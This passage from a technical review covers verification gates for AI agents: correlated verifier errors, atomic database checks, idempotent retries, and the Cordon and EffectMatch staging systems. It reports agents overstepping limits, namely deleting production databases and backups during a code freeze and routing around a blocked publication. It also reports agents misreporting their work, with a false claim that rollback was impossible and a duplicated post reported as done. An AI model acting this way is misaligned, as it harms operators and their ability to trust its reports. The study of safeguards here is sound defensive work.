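Giving the agent better evidence was not enough either. Zheng and colleagues let the agent revise each of 192 unsafe proposals after seeing another view. Of these, 92.2% were still unsafe after a reading from A′ and 69.8% after a reading from B, so a gate would still have had to stop most of them.

### The mathematics of correlated verifiers

If two verifiers made independent errors, multiplying their false-approval rates would give the rate for the pair. The verifiers' separate results allow a comparison between that prediction and the pair's actual rate. Qwen3-4B alone, reading A′, approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals.

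| Second check | Its own false-approval rate | Prediction for the pair if errors were independent | Observed for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on A′ again | 75.4% | 56.6% | 74.2% |
| Phi-4-mini on A′ | 63.6% | 47.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-4B on B | 37.3% | 28.0% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4-mini on B | 25.4% | 19.1% | 22.9% |

When both verifiers read A′, the pair did hardly better than the second verifier, Phi-4-mini, alone, because Qwen3-4B had also approved nearly every unsafe proposal that Phi-4-mini approved. The rates imply that the correlation between the two verifiers' errors was about 0.73 when both read A′ and 0.20 when Phi-4-mini read B instead.

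Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out what such correlation does to a longer series of gates. Let α be the chance that a verifier approves one particular wrong proposal. Some mistakes are easy to spot and have an α near 0, while blind spots have an α near 1. A given wrong proposal passes k gates with probability αᵏ. If p₀ is the share of proposals that are right and the gates never reject a right one, then

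```
m_k = average of α^k over all wrong proposals
r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × m_k)
```

where r_k is the share of accepted proposals that are right. Independence is the special case in which α is the same for every wrong proposal. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong proposal is

```
ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ × (1 − m₁))
```

Suppose half of all proposals are right, a single gate approves 30% of the wrong ones, and ρ is 0.3. Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here a = 0.70 and b = 1.63. The share of remaining wrong proposals that each gate approves is then (a + j) / (a + b + j), where j is the number of gates already passed:

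```
gate 1:  0.70 / 2.33 = 0.30
gate 2:  1.70 / 3.33 = 0.51
gate 3:  2.70 / 4.33 = 0.62
gate 4:  3.70 / 5.33 = 0.69
gate 5:  4.70 / 6.33 = 0.74
all five:              0.049
```

Of 1,000 proposals, all 500 right ones and about 25 of the 500 wrong ones pass all five gates, so 4.7% of accepted proposals are wrong. If the gates were independent, a wrong proposal would have a 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, chance of passing all five. About one would get through, and 0.24% of accepted proposals would be wrong. Assuming independence therefore understates the failure rate by a factor of almost 20. Each gate does worse than the one before because the earlier gates have removed the obvious mistakes.

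When verifiers share a blind spot, adding more gates can improve accuracy only up to a limit. If half of all proposals are right (p₀ = 0.5) and every verifier approves the same 10% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proposals that are right cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Every competent verifier that reads only A′ has this kind of blind spot for withdrawn approvals.

When the model includes false rejections, extra gates can even lower the share of accepted proposals that are right. In one of Han's examples, a gate accepts 67% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones on average. This share rises from 69% after one gate to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then, the remaining wrong proposals are ones that nearly always pass, while the gates still reject some right ones.

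A team can estimate ρ by collecting wrong proposals from its own agent and asking the verifier for two verdicts on each. Estimating the limit takes many more verdicts, because an error that a verifier approves 97% of the time is hard to distinguish from one it always approves. Han tested these methods only on synthetic data.

Measurements on real models also show strong correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

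```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might give a different figure. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the judges' errors on disputed items may be defensible.

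A verifier's errors can also cluster by question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the same prompt. The verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530, so eight answers provide about as much information about its error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero where the verifier only had to normalise units or degree signs and much higher where it had to interpret fractions, roots or intervals. Testing a verifier on many answers to a few questions therefore gives a much less precise estimate of its error rate than the number of answers suggests.

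### Agreement doesn't reveal where evidence came from

A gate that sees only two approvals can't tell whether they rest on separate evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that are each right 70% of the time. Suppose both reports state that a proposal is safe, and safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the proposal is safe remains 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

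```
0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84.5%
```

The gate receives the same two reports in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both. The gate also needs a record of which source each report used.

Different reports from one source are not always worthless. If several agents read the same noisy document, averaging their readings removes some of their individual mistakes, but it can't remove an error in the document. Bara writes this for numerical estimates as

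```
precision = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m)
```

where σ² is the variance of the source's error, ν² is the variance of each reader's own error, and m is the number of readers. As m grows, the precision approaches 1/σ² and stops there. If the readers share a model and tend to misread the document in the same way, the limit is lower still.

Bara tested this with a small Claude model that estimated companies' revenue from invented memos. A method that treated every report as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one report per company, they contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, they contained it only 26% of the time, because the ranges were far too narrow. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time.

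In a further test, Bara tried to detect copied reports by grouping those with similar explanations, but this did not work. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the estimated number of sources by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number from one to four changed the estimate by 0.04. Bara changed the style artificially, so ordinary reports may be less misleading. Records of where evidence came from also have limits, since two sources that look separate can depend on a third that nobody recorded. VP-CONTROL avoids this problem by giving the gate the correct relationship between A, A′ and B, which a company would have to establish for itself.

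### Choosing checks by cost and risk

To avoid the cost of reading B for every proposal, Zheng and colleagues also built a policy that chooses among 37 plans. A plan might run the database's rule check and then read B if the check passes. A model call on A′ costs 1 unit, a call on B costs 3, the database check costs 2 and a person's decision costs 10. These costs are assumed, not measured in time or money.

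The policy sorts cases by what the software can observe, including the age of the agent's reading, the status of the last tool call, reported faults in A′ and B, and whether the database check is available. For each group of cases it picks the plan with the lowest value of

```
cost − 4 × safe coverage + ν × risk
```

Safe coverage is the share of tasks that reach their goal safely without a person. Risk is the estimated share that end in an unsafe commit, and ν is the weight the operator gives to risk. For example, suppose plan X costs 3 units, with 50% coverage and 10% risk, and plan Y costs 8, with 30% coverage and 1% risk. If ν is 20, X scores 3 and Y scores 7, so the policy picks X, which has the lower score. If ν is 100, X scores 11 and Y scores 7.8, so it picks Y.

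To choose ν, Zheng and colleagues tried increasingly permissive policies on eight templates that they had not used for training. They stopped when an upper estimate of the risk exceeded a target and kept the last policy that met the target. The estimate is approximate, so meeting the target does not guarantee that the true risk is within it. The table shows results on the test templates.

| Policy | Unsafe commits | Safe coverage | Sent to a person | Cost per task |
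|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Two models on A′ | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B on B | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Database check, then Qwen3-4B on B | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.82 |
| Chosen plans, 5% risk target | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 4.96 |
| Chosen plans, budget of two models on A′ | 12.7% | 51.7% | 2.1% | 1.99 |
| Chosen plans, budget of Qwen3-4B on B | 5.7% | 45.3% | 16.6% | 3.37 |

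Choosing plans case by case gave much lower risk than a fixed check at a similar cost. The 1.9% figure is the share of all tasks that ended in an unsafe commit, including tasks the policy sent to a person, and it assumes that the person always decides safely. Out of 1,000 tasks, the policy completed 382 safely and made an unsafe commit in 19, so about 4.7% of those 401 tasks were unsafe. With targets of 1% or 2%, eight templates were too few to show that any useful policy was safe enough, and the system sent almost everything to a person.

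The policy often failed on faults that were missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues removed one fault condition at a time from the training data and tested the policy on it. With the 5% target, unsafe commits reached 26% when an earlier action might already have taken effect and 16% when an update was incomplete. When A and A′ were both stale, the policy found no plan that met the target and sent every case to a person, which was safe but automated nothing.

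The version limited to one reading from B did worse in that last test. It made unsafe commits in 30% of tasks, compared with 5% for a fixed rule of always reading B. Presumably the policy had learned that readings from A′ were usually good enough, because the shared copy had never failed in its training cases. A team that expects unfamiliar faults may do better by always taking an independent reading, even if a learned policy scores higher on past cases.

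### A change between the check and the write

Every result so far comes from a simulation in which the state stays still while the gate works. For the live test, Zheng and colleagues ran a small web service with an SQLite database on one computer, and a separate program, the writer, that could change the same data. The agent's tasks were to migrate a schema, make a data snapshot the current one, or restart a failed job. Each gate faced 216 episodes, of which 36 contained a deliberate race:

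1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The gate reads the current data and finishes its checks.
3. The writer changes the data and commits. In the harmful cases, it withdraws an approval or makes another condition false.
4. The gate's software sends the agent's action to the database.
5. The database carries out the action unless a check inside the same transaction stops it.

A synchronisation barrier held back step 4 until the writer had finished. In the harmful cases, the evidence the gate collected in step 2 was correct at the time but no longer true in step 5.

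Zheng and colleagues compared model verifiers with two kinds of rule check. The partial check covered the technical conditions and repeated actions but not approvals, while the full check covered every condition. They ran the partial check both as a separate step before the write and as an atomic check inside the write transaction.

| Gate | Unsafe commits in the 36 races | Unsafe in all 216 episodes | Completed safely |
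|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, shared copy | 12 | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with an independent reading | 12 | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial check before the write | 16 | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial atomic check | 9 | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Chosen plans with the partial atomic check | 9 | 4.2% | 68.5% |
| Full atomic check | 0 | 0% | 81.0% |

The independent reading gave no protection in the races, because both verifiers had read their evidence before the change. The two-model gates made fewer unsafe commits than the separate precheck, probably because Phi-4-mini rejected almost every migration, safe or unsafe. Moving the partial check into the transaction prevented seven unsafe commits. The remaining nine all involved approvals or other conditions that the check didn't cover.

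The full atomic check allowed no unsafe commits in 216 episodes, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. The scoring used the same conditions as the check, so this result confirms only that the check worked as written. The difference between the precheck and the partial atomic check was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because the test had only 12 task definitions. The reason for the difference is still clear, because all the extra failures occurred in the races.

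*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026), a follow-up on the PostgreSQL database, found that when a change was forced into the gap between check and write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without a precheck. When other programs wrote at random times, at most 0.2% of writes after a precheck were unsafe, because the check and the write were so close together. Model verifiers leave a much longer gap. In the SQLite test, the two-model gates took about six seconds, or 2.4 seconds excluding model loading time. If a gate uses both model verifiers and an atomic check, the verifiers should therefore finish before the atomic check begins.

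Zheng and colleagues recommend a full atomic check when the database can evaluate every condition, because model verifiers added nothing to that check in their test. Choosing among other checks is useful for conditions that the database can't evaluate.

### What the atomic check should compare

An atomic check can test whether a record has changed or whether the action's conditions still hold. Heng's gate for the steel order tests for change, by comparing version numbers. In the PostgreSQL follow-up, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note, the version number rises and a version check blocks the promotion, although the note has no bearing on it. A condition check lets the promotion through. In outline, it is one database statement:

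```
UPDATE snapshots
SET    promoted = true
WHERE  id = 17
  AND  validation = 'PASSED'
  AND  promoted = false
  AND  policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND  integrity = 'OK'
```

If any condition is false, the database changes nothing. Across 16 operations with 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write in the cases its rules covered.

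A version check is reliable only if the software records which version the agent read. When the follow-up relied on the models to report that version, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals.

The follow-up also included five hazards that the written conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval. The condition check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the other two because the relevant change was in another table.

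In one of those two hazards, the agent prepares to delete a file that nothing refers to, and another program meanwhile adds a reference to it in a separate table. Adding the condition "and no references exist" to the delete statement prevented the error when the reference was already committed. The condition failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because the statement read a database snapshot taken before the reference was committed. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first and the deletion checked for references after obtaining the lock. Even a single statement can therefore miss a change to related data unless the programs that write that data follow the same locking rule.

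Approvals often belong to another service, which makes the schema example harder to solve. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes a deployment whose approval is withdrawn while the software, its target and its specification stay the same, so a version check on the deployment still passes. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a permit that expires, works once and names the exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same transaction as the write.

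The permit has to cover the whole action because separate facts can all be current without the action being approved. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is still current, so a gate that checks these facts separately would accept a change to version 8 that no active approval covers.

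Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories describing related faults in three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover the action the product carried out, and in five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

Stronger models didn't remove the problem. Santos-Grueiro tested five, including GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, with instructions that stated the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted them to a withdrawn approval, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have found out by rereading the record. After a timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models almost always stopped. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the resource published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service that also checked authority published none. In 11 of those 12 cases, after the second service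 blocked the change, the agent published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

The information an agent receives after a refusal affects how often it retries the same action. The follow-up compared four messages in cases where no retry was safe. Agents told only that the version had changed, and shown a possibly stale copy, retried in 48.2% of cases. When they were shown the true current state instead, they retried in 26.6%. The rate was 5.2% when the message explained that a condition had failed and included the current state, and 1.6% when it also named the condition. The gate would have blocked these retries anyway, but reducing them avoids wasted work.

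### Lost responses and idempotent requests

A correct check and a correct write can still lead to a duplicate if the confirmation never arrives. In another condition of the live test, the service committed the action and then closed the connection without answering. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. *RetryBench* (2026) lists three possibilities after such a timeout: the action failed before it started, it is still running, or it has finished but a later reading doesn't show it yet. Retrying is right in the first case but can create a duplicate in the other two.

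Checking before a retry reduces the risk of a duplicate but doesn't remove it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) records a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing a product announcement on LinkedIn. It listed the recent posts and then published the announcement again. The first request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed.

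An idempotent request solves this by carrying an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. The service stores the identifier and the result of the action. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action. In a second case from the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 included such an identifier when it posted to Mastodon. The request timed out after the post had gone through, and the agent's retry did not create a second post.

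In the live database test, the service received 96 repeated requests with their original identifiers and produced no duplicate effects. Without identifiers, repeated snapshot promotions switched the current snapshot again and added second entries to the audit log. These repeats accounted for four unsafe commits. The other two kinds of task caused no duplicates even without identifiers, because SQLite rejected attempts to add a column that already existed or to start a second active attempt at the same job.

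The identifier has to distinguish a retry from a new action with the same content. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time period:

```
key = hash(agent, action type, content, time period)
```

If the software recalculated this key for each attempt, a retry would get a new key and could create a duplicate if it fell in the next time period or if the model changed a word of the message. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same person could share a key if they fell in the same period, and the service would then make only one. It is safer for the software to create the key once for each intended action, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry without involving the model.

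## Holding a whole task's effects until it is checked: Cordon

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a code freeze at the time, meant to prevent any change to production systems. The agent then told Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

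Nothing enforced the freeze, so the agent's commands took effect immediately. If the agent had worked on a private copy of the database, its commands would have emptied only the copy, and the live records would have stayed until someone accepted the change. Replit later separated development databases from production ones, which gives part of this protection. Holding back database changes would not have corrected the agent's false statement about the rollback.

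A rule that checks each call separately, like the rules in the airline tests, could also have blocked a deletion during a freeze. But some harmful tasks consist entirely of calls that such rules would allow.

### An outage report that leaks a secret

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system built for such tasks. In their main example, a company asks an agent to diagnose an outage, and the agent makes four tool calls:

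1. It reads the application logs, which contain an API key, a password that programs use.
2. It runs commands that summarise the failures.
3. It writes a note on how to fix them.
4. It prepares a message to the on-call engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Each call is reasonable on its own, but the summary comes from a file that contains a secret, and the message carries the summary to an outside service. A filter that searches outgoing messages for keys would catch an exact copy but could miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up.

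Chen and colleagues state the limit of such filters formally. Let H be the full history of a task and π(H) the part of it available to a particular check. If a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ satisfy π(H) = π(H′), no check limited to that part can reliably distinguish them.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this limit with 38 pairs of business tasks. A reviewer saw identical information before execution for both runs in a pair, but one run had a hidden extra effect. As the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol allowed both runs in eight pairs and stopped both in the other 30. Allowing more harmless runs would have let through an equal number of additional harmful ones. A check that compared the results after execution distinguished the harmless run from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

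### Prepare, validate, then commit or abort

Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It intercepts tool calls as the agent's software sends them and takes the task through three phases.

In the prepare phase, the agent works as usual, but Cordon keeps its changes private. File changes go to a separate copy, which Chen and colleagues call shadow state. If the agent reads a file it has changed, it gets its own version, while everyone else still sees the original. Outgoing actions wait in a queue called the effect outbox. The entry for the Slack message records its destination, its content, where the content came from, whether the agent has permission to send it, its status, and an identifier that keeps it from being sent twice.

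Cordon also records lineage, meaning which result came from which. It labels each tool result and adds a link whenever a later step uses it:

```
log → summary → Slack message
```

In the validate phase, Cordon examines the private changes, the queue, the lineage and the agent's permissions together. Validation fails if Cordon finds a path from a secret to an outside channel that is not authorised to receive material derived from that secret.

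In the last phase, Cordon either commits the task, copying the approved changes to the real files and releasing the queued messages, or aborts it, discarding the copies and canceling the queue. If the policy requires a person to decide, the message stays in the queue until that person answers, and any approval covers only that action.

Chen and colleagues state the commit condition as

```
commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)
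```

A task's transaction T may commit only if it meets the current constraints C_t, its outgoing actions E are still in the queue, and its local writes W and deletions D can still be undone. C_t consists of what the user wants at time t, what the agent has permission to do, and what the system's policy allows.

If the message had already gone out, a failed validation would come too late to stop it. If a deletion could not be undone, an abort would leave the shared state changed. The time in C_t matters because someone may withdraw a permission while the agent is working. But as the database races showed, catching a withdrawal between validation and release requires another check at the moment of sending.

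Tracking lineage is probably the hardest part, because every tool result the model reads can influence anything it writes afterwards. If Cordon treated all text written after the log as derived from the secret, it would hold up many harmless messages. If it followed only explicit uses of a result, it could miss something the model repeated from memory. A correct link can also lead to a false rejection, because Cordon counts the summary as derived from the secret even when the summary no longer contains the key. Chen and colleagues measured how many risky tasks Cordon stopped, but not how accurate its links were.

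### The nine conditions behind "valid"

Chen and colleagues list nine invariants, which are conditions that must hold before anything in the task can commit. They fall into three groups.

| Purpose | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Control where information goes | No secret, or result derived from one, reaches an unauthorised destination |
| | The lineage record follows a result through every transformation |
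| Control what changes, and when | Untrusted input does not lead to a sensitive local change unless the current constraints allow it |
| | Outgoing actions wait until the task has passed validation and commits |
| | An abort, refusal, timeout or rollback restores everything reversible |
| | The transaction includes every operation with side effects, or Cordon records a violation |
| Limit authority and keep records | The agent's authority extends no further than the task needs |
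| | A person's approval covers one transaction, action, destination and period |
| | Decisions, releases, violations and recoveries leave a durable record |

The conditions about information depend on the condition that every operation is included. If a program outside Cordon copies the log to another file, the lineage has a gap, and a later message based on that file can look harmless.

Cordon either rejects tools whose effects it cannot describe or records them as violations. Recording alone lets the action through, so the gate fails open for these tools unless the operator chooses rejection.

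Someone also has to supply the policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a cleanup command that deletes many files inside a folder where it has permission to work. Cordon aborts the task because the number of deletions exceeds a threshold. Whoever supplies the policy has to set that threshold high enough to allow ordinary cleanups but low enough to stop a large accidental deletion.

### Recovery after a crash

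A crash during the commit can leave some files updated and others not. Cordon therefore first writes a manifest of the changes, deletions and outgoing actions it is about to carry out. Recovery after a crash depends on how far the task had got.

| Last stage on record | What recovery does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of any command running | Aborts the task |
| Running, with partial records | Sends the task to a person, because Cordon cannot prove how far the commands got |
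| Validating | Returns the task to validation |
| About to commit | Completes the commit if the private files and their targets still match the manifest; otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Leaves the result alone and deals only with unfinished outgoing actions |

During recovery, Cordon keeps waiting messages in the queue and leaves cancelled ones cancelled. It resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. When it can't tell whether the attempt failed, it records the uncertainty and hands the case over for review or compensation. LogAct, another system, instead recovers by inspecting a log.

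Chen and colleagues report no experiments in which they deliberately crashed Cordon, so there is no measure of how well this procedure works. Zhang and colleagues did crash-test EffectMatch, their system for holding changes until they have been checked. They stopped its process at different points in 18 business tasks, five times each. When it stopped before saving any changes, the original data survived in all 90 runs. When it stopped after saving the data but before recording its verdict, the data was correct in all 90 runs, but EffectMatch blocked the follow-up work every time because it found no verdict. This fail-closed behaviour leaves a person or another program to sort out the blocked tasks.

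### Why a sent message can only be compensated

Rollback works on files because Cordon controls both the old version and the new one. Once the Slack message has gone out, engineers may have read it and other programs may have copied it, and deleting it doesn't remove those copies. The company can revoke the leaked key, which makes the copies useless, and post a corrected summary. These are compensations, later actions that offset an effect. Chen and colleagues take the idea from sagas, a method for long-running database work published by Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987.

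Compensation can cause damage too. For example, revoking the key would also stop every other program that uses it. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a gate that refuses a compensation if other committed work still depends on what it would reverse. In the paper's example, a customer must not get a refund that reverses a reservation while shipped items still depend on the reservation.

Mnemosyne has a related rule that forbids a repair from removing the evidence of the problem it is supposed to fix unless the gate has confirmed that the problem is gone. Without such a rule, an agent investigating an outage could appear to succeed by deleting a failing test or silencing an alert.

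Zhang and colleagues require fresh approval for every compensation because each is a new action with its own consequences. A team can have a person approve a compensation in advance, but only for the cases the team foresees.

### The test with 45 risky tasks

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. Each involved one of five risks:

- a write to a sensitive file
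- a command that makes such a write indirectly
- a secret sent to an outside service
- a command that uploads data derived from a secret
- a deletion of many files

The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, it committed a forbidden effect in all 45 tasks. Cordon stopped all 45 before they committed.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues built nine adapters, each meant to reproduce a kind of existing defence, such as prompt guards, sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs) and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 of the 45 tasks before commit, missed 26, and detected five only after the damage was done.

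In one task, an agent investigating a checkout fault reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command adds data to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Neither the note nor the command's name reveals this change, and the adapters could miss it. Cordon ran the command on private copies, detected which file had changed, and blocked the change.

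The figure of 14 out of 45 combines the results of all the adapters. Each adapter was tested on only five tasks, one for each risk, and no task tested a combination of defences. A company that used a sandbox, an output filter and tool rules together might have stopped more.

The perfect score is also weak evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar risks. Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks, Cordon's policy and the adapters, and they describe the nine invariants as a way to define violations in test workloads. As with the full atomic check on the live database, the result mainly confirms that the gate works as written. Even if the 45 tasks were a random sample of risky work, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

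A better test would pair each risky task with a harmless one that looks similar. For the outage task, the harmless version could be summarizing a log that contains no key. A gate that blocked every Slack message would stop all the leaks but fail on the harmless tasks.

### Benign tasks and speed

The tests on ordinary tasks partly address this concern. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent solved 87.5% of a subset of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, it solved 100% both with and without Cordon, which suggests those tasks were easy for it. Chen and colleagues do not give the size of either subset, but the τ-bench scores would fit 40 runs, in which case the difference is a single run. The results make it unlikely that Cordon breaks most ordinary work, but they can't rule out a false-rejection rate of a few percent.

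Tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for approval. Much of the saving came from stopping risky tasks early, so the agent did not run the remaining steps. All 45 tasks measured were risky, so the saving would not carry over to harmless ones.

Including waiting time, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds, or 22.7% longer, with Cordon when a test setting approved every request. When the setting refused risky requests, tasks took 23.6 seconds. Cordon's own work may be a better measure of ordinary overhead. It made up 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding waiting time. Real approvals could take far longer than those in the test, since a person may not answer for hours.

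### Rollback compared with Git

Chen and colleagues also tested rollback without a language model. They scripted five failed tasks, ran each three times, undid the failed step and checked whether work could continue. For comparison, they used commands from Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code.

| Method | Undoing the change (median) | Whole recovery (median) | Leftover differences (median) | Work could continue |
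|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them but did not restore file permissions that one scripted task had changed. These gaps are a practical reason to record changes by task instead of relying on version control.

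Cordon undoes a change quickly because it copies the working folder before each command. Its whole recovery took almost 80 milliseconds longer than Git's simpler commands, which hardly matters in a task that lasts 25 seconds. The copying may matter more, because the delay grows with the size of the project. To limit this delay, Cordon leaves out some large or fast-changing folders, including the one where Git stores a project's history. A command that needs or changes those folders may therefore behave differently under Cordon, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing such cases.

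### Checking the result against an exact list of changes

A system that holds changes back still needs something to check them against. Cordon applies general rules to the whole task, while EffectMatch compares the actual changes with a list the application approved in advance.

Suppose a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command and the database reports success. But the database also has a trigger, a routine that runs automatically when data changes, and it adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction and keeps that transaction open. It makes any delayed triggers run, collects every write to the tables it monitors, and compares the writes with the approval:

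```
approved:  update invoice 4711
observed:  update invoice 4711, insert notification
```

The lists differ, so EffectMatch rolls back both writes. It also doesn't commit if it can't establish that its list of observed changes is complete.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three database tasks, introducing hidden writes, missing rows or altered values. A rule check that read only the agent's commands allowed all 27 faulty runs, because the faults did not change the commands, while EffectMatch allowed none. Both completed all nine fault-free runs.

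Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler form of staging on 206 business tasks. It kept changes in a private copy and discarded them whenever a tool returned an error. When they removed a write from each task, this method committed a wrong result in 138 of 618 runs. It also discarded the correct result in 21 of the 618 runs without faults, because a tool had returned an error from which the agent then recovered. EffectMatch kept all the correct results and committed none of the wrong ones.

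For those 206 tasks, however, Zhang and colleagues gave EffectMatch the correct result, saved from an earlier run. This shows that the comparison works, but a live system has no saved result to compare against. For three database tasks and 12 business tasks, they derived the expected result from the request, the starting data and the business rules. A rule can produce the expected result for "cancel the items that haven't shipped", because the order records determine which items to cancel and how much to refund. Nobody can list the right changes in advance for an open-ended task like "diagnose this outage". Cordon's general rules suit such tasks better, but a wrong diagnosis will still pass if it leaks nothing and breaks no rule.

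Zhang and colleagues also tested live agents in 108 runs on six tasks, with EffectMatch controlling half of the runs. Every run produced the right data, so EffectMatch had no mistakes to catch. Three of the runs it controlled ended without saving their correct results. The researchers traced the problem to the software that should have started the final check, fixed it and repeated those runs successfully.

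### How much work to hold at once

Waiting until the end of a task gives the gate the most evidence but delays the most work. EffectMatch locks the database tables it monitors from its first reading until commit or rollback, so other agents have to wait. This is tolerable because its local checks take milliseconds, but holding locks while a model works would be much more disruptive. Cordon's private copies let other agents keep working, but the originals can change in the meantime, as in optimistic concurrency control. Atomix, a system for agents that share resources, addresses coordination between tasks.

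*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a smaller unit. Each transaction is one cycle in which a data analysis agent explores the data, carries out a step and checks the result. If the check fails, the system discards the step's changes and removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory, but passes on the feedback from the check. If the system restored only the files, a later step could rely on a wrong figure the agent still remembered.

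The check is less certain than a database rule. It combines program errors, another model call and a measure of the model's confidence in its output with and without the evidence it has gathered. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over leading agents in preliminary tests, but the tests compare complete systems and don't isolate the effect of the transactions.

Shorter transactions lose less work when one fails and make results available sooner, but they also make the leak in the outage example harder to catch. If the summary commits in one transaction and the Slack message belongs to the next, the second check can detect the leak only if the lineage from the first is still available. A designer who splits a task therefore needs to keep the lineage for as long as later steps can use the results.

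### Actions that bypass the gate

Cordon can only roll back changes made through the tools it controls. Mnemosyne's guarantees likewise depend on every write going through the gate, and Chang and Geng do not claim to have proved that their program ensures this.

Zhang and colleagues classify services by how much control they give the gate.

| What the service permits | Example | What the gate can do about a wrong result |
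|---|---|---|
| Holding a change before it takes effect | A database transaction, or a draft that is published later | Discard it |
| No holding, but all requests pass through the gate | A remote service whose password only the gate has | Restrict the request beforehand, check the result afterwards, and stop later work |
| Neither | An outside service that the gate only partly controls | Check whatever evidence is available and stop later work |

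A gate that reaches one of the last two kinds of service can detect a wrong result but be unable to reverse it. Stopping the follow-up work is still useful. For example, if an agent has sent a payment to the wrong supplier, the next agent should not mark the order as settled.

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows that an agent can get around a safeguard. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the company's founder said that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that the company later got its data back.

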